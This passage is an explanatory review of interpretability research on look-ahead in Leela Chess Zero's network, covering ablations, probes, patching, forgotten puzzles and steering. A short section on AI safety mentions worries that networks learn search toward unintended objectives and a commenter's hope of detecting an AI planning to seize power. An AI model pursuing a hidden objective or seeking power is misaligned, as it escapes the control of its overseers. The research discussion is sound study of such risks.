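In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of this head's 4,096 attention weights was the one that carries information from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's. The researchers set only this weight to zero, which is called an ablation. In the example, the ablation stops L12H12 from passing information from h4 to g6.

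This ablation lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A reduction of 1.5 lowers a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The network calculates about 1.5 million attention weights for each position, so a single one rarely matters this much. The head's layer also fits the patching results, in which the 3rd move's target square was important around layers 10 and 11 and the 1st move's target square mattered most after layer 12.

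In most puzzles the ablation caused a drop of less than 1.5. The information may take other routes there, or the network may not depend on it. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on software for studying reward models, notes that setting values to zero can put a network into states it never reaches in normal use. The damage might then come from the unusual state rather than the missing information. This is less likely because removing all the other 4,095 weights, a larger disturbance, did less harm.

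The result was the opposite in puzzles where the 1st and 2nd moves ended on different squares. Removing the 4,095 weights did more damage than removing the one, and L12H12 mattered less overall. The researchers suggest that the head may do a different job in these puzzles. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) also found that L12H12 mattered most when the two moves shared a target square.

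White's knight move and Black's capture both land on g6, so the head could be sending information there because of the capture rather than the knight move. To check, the researchers used puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares and blocked the path from the 3rd move's square to the 2nd move's. This had even less effect than blocking the path to the 1st move's square, so the head is probably responding to the player's own move.

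L12H12 carries information from a later move to an earlier one. The researchers also looked for heads that work out the consequences of a later move. They inspected attention patterns and found what they call piece-movement heads, of which 22 follow knight moves, 27 follow bishop moves and 29 follow rook moves. If the third move is a rook move, the rook heads could help determine what the rook would attack from its new square.

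To test this, the researchers blocked information leaving the 3rd move's target square, but only in the heads for the type of piece that makes the 3rd move. They kept the link to the piece's starting square so that the network could still represent the move. In the example, the rook heads could pass information from h4 to d4, but not to the king's square or any other. The example only illustrates the method, because the researchers ran this test on puzzles that continue after the 3rd move and so have further consequences to work out.

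The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other types of piece, or blocking information from a random square, had little effect. The network therefore relies on the information these heads carry from this particular square. But this intervention is much broader than the one in L12H12. For a rook move, it removes 63 weights in each of 29 heads, or 1,827 in total. Piece-movement heads probably also track simpler things, such as what each piece attacks now, and losing that information may cause some of the damage.

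### Reading the 3rd move from the activations

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations. Jenner and colleagues trained one to predict the 3rd move's target square. They gave it the same form as an attention score, because L12H12 so often links that square to the 1st move's target square:

s_y = (U h_y) · (V h_t1) + c

Here t1 is the 1st move's target square, y is a candidate for the 3rd move's target square, and h is the list of 768 numbers for a square after a given layer. Training adjusts the bias c and the matrices U and V, each of which reduces 768 numbers to 32. The probe is bilinear, meaning its score depends linearly on the numbers for each of the two squares. It turns the scores into probabilities the same way an attention head turns its scores into weights. In the example, the probe receives g6 as t1, scores all 64 squares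 and succeeds if h4 scores highest. A second probe of the same form then predicts the 3rd move's starting square, which is d4 in the example.

The researchers trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Accuracy for the target square mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% after layer 12. On a copy of the network with random weights, the same kind of probe reached only 15%. Guessing among 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time, so even a random network passes on some useful information about the position. The difference between 15% and 92% comes from what the network learned in training, not from the probe alone.

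Such high accuracy is possible because the puzzles were chosen to have an obvious reply and a single best continuation. A larger difficulty is that a network may contain information it does not use. Jenner told Filan that the probe result alone would be suggestive but hard to interpret. When the researchers subtracted the probe's direction from the activations, the network often played worse, but other changes did similar damage. Evidence would have been stronger if adding such a direction had made the network choose a different move, but the researchers have no such result.

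The probe clearly concerns future moves, but it cannot show that they affect the network's choice. Patching and ablation show that certain information affects the choice, but linking that information to future moves takes some interpretation. Because both kinds of evidence point to the same squares and roughly the same layers, together they support look-ahead more strongly than any one experiment would alone.

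### How general is the result?

The effects are often large, but some puzzles showed none, even after the filtering. The researchers examined some of these by hand and could often suggest a reason, though Jenner acknowledged to Filan that these explanations might not convince readers. All the experiments gave weaker results when the 1st and 2nd moves had different target squares. Such puzzles make up only 17% of the set, so the averages mainly reflect lines in which the opponent immediately captures the piece that has just moved.

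Less is known about ordinary positions. In the comments on the post, Jenner wrote that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in normal ones. Jenner guessed that the network always looks ahead to some extent, but that heuristics alone often determine the move.

The study follows a single line of play in each puzzle, so it does not test for internal search. Jenner strongly suspects that the network sometimes compares lines, and described one informal trial to Filan. The researchers set up positions in which either of two first moves led to mate. The network's evaluation stayed high when they interfered with one of the moves, but fell by more than the two separate effects combined when they interfered with both. This would make sense if the network registered that either move was enough to win. They tried only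 a few positions and never published the trial, because suitable puzzles were hard to find automatically.

The study also does not give a full mechanism. It identifies some of the heads involved, but does not explain how the network finds a line, judges it and uses that judgement to choose a move. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined BT4 in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* and still described the understanding of Leela's internal computation as incomplete.

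### Jenner's view of its value for AI safety

Some AI safety researchers worry that a network could learn to search for ways to achieve an objective, and that the objective might not be the one its developers intended. Jenner and colleagues suggest that networks like Leela's could be simple test cases for such risks. In the post, Jenner calls the results scientifically interesting but "only mildly useful for AI safety".

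One reason is that much of the concern is about systems that represent their objective explicitly, so that the same search could serve a different goal. Jenner thinks Leela's network is unlikely to work like this, since any search it has learned is probably specific to chess and full of heuristics. Jenner also doubts that a rough, high-level understanding of a network would be directly useful for safety.

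Planning is also unusually easy to look for in chess. The rules are simple and fully known, and stronger engines can supply the correct line, so the researchers knew which future move to look for. With a system that acts in the real world, they might have no examples of actions whose reasons they knew.

One commenter hoped that similar methods could reveal whether a future AI system was planning to seize power. Jenner conceded that an explicit objective might matter less for such uses than the post had suggested. But the results could not even establish whether Leela's network is trying to win or pursuing another objective that usually coincides with winning. Jenner was reasonably optimistic that researchers could answer this for Leela with a lot more work.

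## How far does the look-ahead reach, and does it decide the move?

The 2024 study examined a single line of play, mostly as far as the third move, in puzzles chosen to bring out look-ahead. Researchers have since examined whether the network follows lines further, whether it compares them, and how often look-ahead determines its move.

### A test of the network's winning chances

The first published challenge was *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, posted on the forum LessWrong by the user p.b. in September 2024. In comments on Jenner's post, p.b. had already argued that the findings also fit what p.b. called multi-move patterns. For example, a network could learn that the knight sacrifice on g6 often works when the king is on h8, the queen covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. More training would teach it exceptions, such as a black knight on g2 that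 guards h4. This network would also need information about h4, so patching that square would lower its odds of finding the move too. But a pattern helps only in the kinds of position that training covered, while a general procedure for playing out moves would also work on new combinations.

In the post, p.b. reasoned that if the network chooses the first move of a mating combination because it has found the mate, its value output should also predict a win with high probability. To make learned patterns less useful, p.b. tested the network on composed chess problems, which look different from positions in ordinary games. Of 193,704 problems from the German association Schwalbe, 1,895 had normal rules, a solution that Stockfish confirmed, and only one winning move.

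The network chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the mate problems. It put the chance of winning at only about 40% in the mates it solved, whatever their length, and at about 30% in those it missed. It also solved long mates more often than short ones, although people and search programs find long ones harder. When White was far behind in material, the predicted chance of winning fell to about zero, even in problems the network had solved. p.b. took this to rule out deliberate calculation as a substantial part of the network's skill, though look-ahead might still help occasionally.

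One of the 2024 study's authors replied that the problems were probably too hard, and that the network might often pick the right first move because it looks natural, without calculating why it works. The study's filters were meant to remove such cases. The author predicted that the study's experiments would show smaller effects on these problems and that the network would often get later moves wrong. The author also thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of the network's strength. p.b. replied that they did not disagree much, because the study claimed only look-ahead, while the post argued against search, meaning a deliberate pass through the possible outcomes.

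The post is therefore evidence against internal search, at least the kind that follows difficult mates to the end. It is compatible with the narrower finding that representations of future moves influence the choice in some positions. p.b. suggested that short problems tend to have more surprising first moves, so the result for long mates is only weak evidence against search.

Later measurements also weaken the argument from winning chances. Sandmann and colleagues found that the network's average predicted probability of winning was 63.0% in puzzles that it solved and that passed the 2024 study's filters, and 21.6% in comparable puzzles that it failed. That gap is about four times the one p.b. found, though the two groups of puzzles may differ in other ways.

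They also found that the value of a position roughly matches the average value after each legal move, weighted by the policy. Suppose the policy gives the winning move 40%, and the network predicts a 90% chance of winning after that move and 10% after any other. The weighted average is 42%, close to p.b.'s figure. A position can therefore get a moderate value because the policy is split between moves, even when the network correctly evaluates the winning one.

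### Following a line further

To see how far the look-ahead extends, Cruz first sorted the puzzles by the squares on which the moves land. Each label has one digit per move. A new target square gets the next number, and a repeated square keeps its number. In the example, the knight and the capturing pawn both land on g6 and the rook lands on h4, so the label is 112. A puzzle with three different target squares is a 123. In a 122, the player's second move lands on the square the opponent just moved to.

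Cruz reused the 2024 puzzles for lines of up to five moves and collected about 2,200 new puzzles with seven-move lines. The filters for the seven-move lines were looser. The weaker network could give the first move a probability of up to 20%, and the opponent's reply did not have to be obvious.

Patching the 5th move's target square made the correct first move less likely in most types of puzzle. The effect was strong in type 11223, moderate in 11234 and almost absent in 11233. Patching the 3rd move's target square had the largest effect in 112, followed by 123 and then 122. At both distances, the effect was largest when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved to a different square. This suggests that the network reuses some of the same mechanisms at different depths instead of learning each depth separately. That is some evidence against the view that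 the network has only learned a collection of unrelated patterns, but a pattern could also be general enough to apply at several points in a line.

The evidence that the network looks ahead to the 7th move, the player's fourth, was weak. Patching that move's square had a small effect in most types. In type 1123456, a probe for the square did only slightly better than the same probe on a network with random weights. Cruz concludes that the 7th move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead. Probes could also locate the opponent's moves, but patching their squares had no significant direct effect.

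The attention head L12H12, which links the 3rd move to the 1st in many of the 2024 puzzles, was important in only some types of puzzle. Patching it lowered the log odds of the correct move by 0.73 in type 112, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to about 33%. In types 122 and 123, patching any single head had little effect. In some five-move puzzles, L12H12 also carried information from the 5th move's square directly to the 1st move's.

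L12H12 had more effect when the line ended in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, had more effect in five-move lines that ended without it. Cruz proposed a rule for when L12H12 responds, but some puzzle types did not fit it. In type 12334, the head linked the 3rd move to the 1st, although the rule predicted a link from the 5th. The look-ahead therefore seems to depend on several specialised routes, and researchers have not yet found the main ones for every type of puzzle.

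### Positions with two good lines

None of this shows that the network compares lines. Jenner told Filan that the 2024 team would ideally have found a clear search tree inside the network but had to settle for a broader claim. Cruz looked for a comparison in puzzles where the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. In each line, it then had to give at least 70% to one reply and at least 70% to one follow-up. One of the lines had to be the puzzle's solution. The two first moves had to have different target squares, and so did the two follow-ups. Cruz also excluded solutions that ended in checkmate, because the network seems to process those differently. Of about 4 million Lichess puzzles, 609 met these and several other conditions.

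Patching the square of the 3rd move in either of the two lines often made the network more likely to start the other line. Information about a later move in one line therefore affects the choice between the two first moves. This is stronger evidence than the 2024 study offered.

But the network could produce this result without weighing the lines against each other. It could calculate each line separately and combine the results only in the final policy. The policy's probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering one move's score raises the probabilities of the others. If two moves have 50% each and patching lowers the score of B's first move by 0.5, the probability of A's first move rises to 62% even though its own score hasn't changed. The behaviour of L12H12 fits this explanation, since in these puzzles it carried information within each line but not noticeably between them.

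Cruz composed a few positions by hand in which either of two first moves led to mate, and in these the head did link the 3rd move of one line to the 1st move of the other. Jenner's informal trial with two mating moves also suggested that the network combines lines when it estimates its winning chances. Both observations come from a handful of positions. The 609 puzzles are also limited evidence, because Cruz plots results for groups of only 36 to 111 puzzles, and in half or more of the puzzles the two first moves were not equally likely.

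Cruz's test supports the claim that the network follows two lines at once and that both affect the move. It does not show that the network searches in the usual sense, by expanding a tree, evaluating the positions at its ends and comparing them to choose a move. Cruz also acknowledges that the study cannot determine whether the behaviour is true planning or "sophisticated pattern matching", the same difficulty p.b. had raised.

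### Reading a move from every layer

Even when the network looks ahead, what it finds need not determine the move it plays. Sandmann and colleagues studied this with the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020. It shows which move the network would choose if its calculation stopped after a given layer. The lens sets to zero what the later layers would add to each square's running totals, keeps the steps that rescale those totals, and passes the result to the part of the network that produces the policy.

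In one puzzle with the same idea as the knight sacrifice on g6, the policy first favoured queen moves, then captures. The winning knight sacrifice first took the lead after layer 6, with a probability of 27%. A queen check overtook it in layers 9 and 10, and a rook move led in layer 12 with 52%. The sacrifice then regained the lead and finished at 88%.

When policies from different layers played each other in a tournament, those from later layers were stronger, but the gains were uneven. The rating rose from 993 after layer 5 to only 1117 after layer 11, then to 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 for the full network. The early ratings may understate what the network has computed by those layers, because the policy calculation was trained on the final layer's output and may work less well on earlier outputs.

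### Forgotten puzzles

In many puzzles, the correct first move ranks first at some layer but not at the output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using the 2024 study's filters, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. They also required the full network to give each of the player's later correct moves a probability above 50% after the correct first move.

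Some of these early solutions could be luck, since the correct move could rank first by chance at any of the 15 layers. But the network often drops them late, which is one argument against luck. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last layer's attention step, so only the feed-forward step that follows could have displaced it.

Repeating the 2024 experiments on the puzzles the network got wrong gives better evidence. Patching the 3rd move's target square still had an unusually large effect. Removing the single attention weight in L12H12 that links the 3rd move to the 1st lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of these puzzles, as it had in the solved ones. Probes predicted the 3rd move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The signs of look-ahead are therefore present even when the network gets the answer wrong.

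Look-ahead may not have produced all the early solutions. The researchers took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching indicated look-ahead and the correct move ranked first after the second-to-last layer. Removing the L12H12 weight took the move out of first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they removed all the head's other weights. Removing a similar weight in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4%. These are minimum estimates, since information can travel by other routes, but they leave more than half the cases unexplained.

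The word "forgotten" also suggests more certainty than the network had. The median probability of the correct move was 26% after the second-to-last layer and 16% in the output. On average, the value output gave a loss a higher probability than a win. In many of these puzzles, the network seems to have treated the right move as a leading candidate without establishing that the move won.

### Do the last layers play too safely?

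In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play. To measure this, they used four terms from the hand-written evaluation of Stockfish 8: the safety of the player's own king, the vulnerability of the opponent's king, and the threats made by each side. For each layer, they calculated how much its preferred moves would change each term:

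Δc = Σ π(m) × [c(after m) − c(before)]

Here π(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m, and c is the term's score. Suppose an attacking move lowers the player's king safety by 20 points and a quiet move raises it by 10. If a layer gives the attacking move 70% and the quiet move 30%, the average change is −11. If a later layer reverses the two probabilities, the average becomes +1, a shift towards safety.

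Across 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats and exposed the opponent's king. The late layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

The team then tried to reverse this preference by steering, or adding a fixed direction to the network's activations. They calculated which direction would most increase the full network's preference for a term, then shifted every square's activations along or against it. The best setting, applied at layer 13, just before the final layer, reduced the importance the network gave to the opponent's threats. It raised the share of puzzles solved in a general set of 10,000 from 88.6% to about 92.5%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but failed 129 it had previously solved. Random directions of the same kind helped far less.

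The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles in the filtered set, which the researchers had not used to choose the setting. The network had originally failed every puzzle in that set, so the result can't show whether steering makes it fail puzzles it used to solve. The 129 new failures are the better guide to that, but they also come from puzzles, where bold moves are right unusually often, so better puzzle results do not show that the steered network would play better chess.

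The steering shows that reducing this preference is often enough to restore the solution, but it is weaker evidence that the preference caused the mistake. Steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved without it. It may work partly by making forcing moves more likely in general, since 98.3% of the forgotten solutions begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice.

The researchers tested this objection by measuring how well each Stockfish term separates such moves from others. Terms that separated them better also tended to recover more puzzles, with a correlation of 0.45. But three of the four safety terms recovered clearly more puzzles than this relation predicted, so the type of move explains only part of the effect. The fourth, the safety of the player's own king, recovered only slightly more.

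Forgotten puzzles also appear in other Leela networks of different sizes, but the team ran the patching and steering on just one. The Stockfish terms are proxies for whatever the network represents, and they measure the position after a single move. The researchers did not identify the mechanism in the last layers that demotes the correct move. A preference for safe play is a plausible main cause in this network, but the evidence for it is less direct than the evidence that the network once ranked the correct move first.

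### What search repairs

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the search that sets the policy's training target also favored the quiet moves, by running it on every forgotten puzzle with the original settings. On average, the search put 93.1% of its weight on the solution, and the solution received the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. Training on these positions would therefore have taught the network the correct move. The researchers think these positions probably never occurred in training, and that a habit which works in most games carried over to them.

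The normal engine recovers most forgotten puzzles after a short search. The researchers compared it with a version that takes its policy from the second-to-last layer:

| Positions searched | Forgotten, normal policy | Forgotten, earlier policy | Solved, normal policy | Solved, earlier policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% | 100.0% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 99.98% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | over 99.99% | 99.6% |
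| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | over 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 100.0% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.99% |

The search succeeds because the network evaluates the position well once the winning move has been made. Its average predicted chance of winning rises from 21.6% before the move to 75.6% after it. A low policy probability delays the search's first visits to the move, but the search visits it more often after finding its high value.

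The final layer makes the forgotten puzzles take more computation to solve, but removing it would weaken a network that plays without search. The earlier policy fails to solve 23.3% of the puzzles that the full network solves in one evaluation, and its tournament rating is about 600 points lower.
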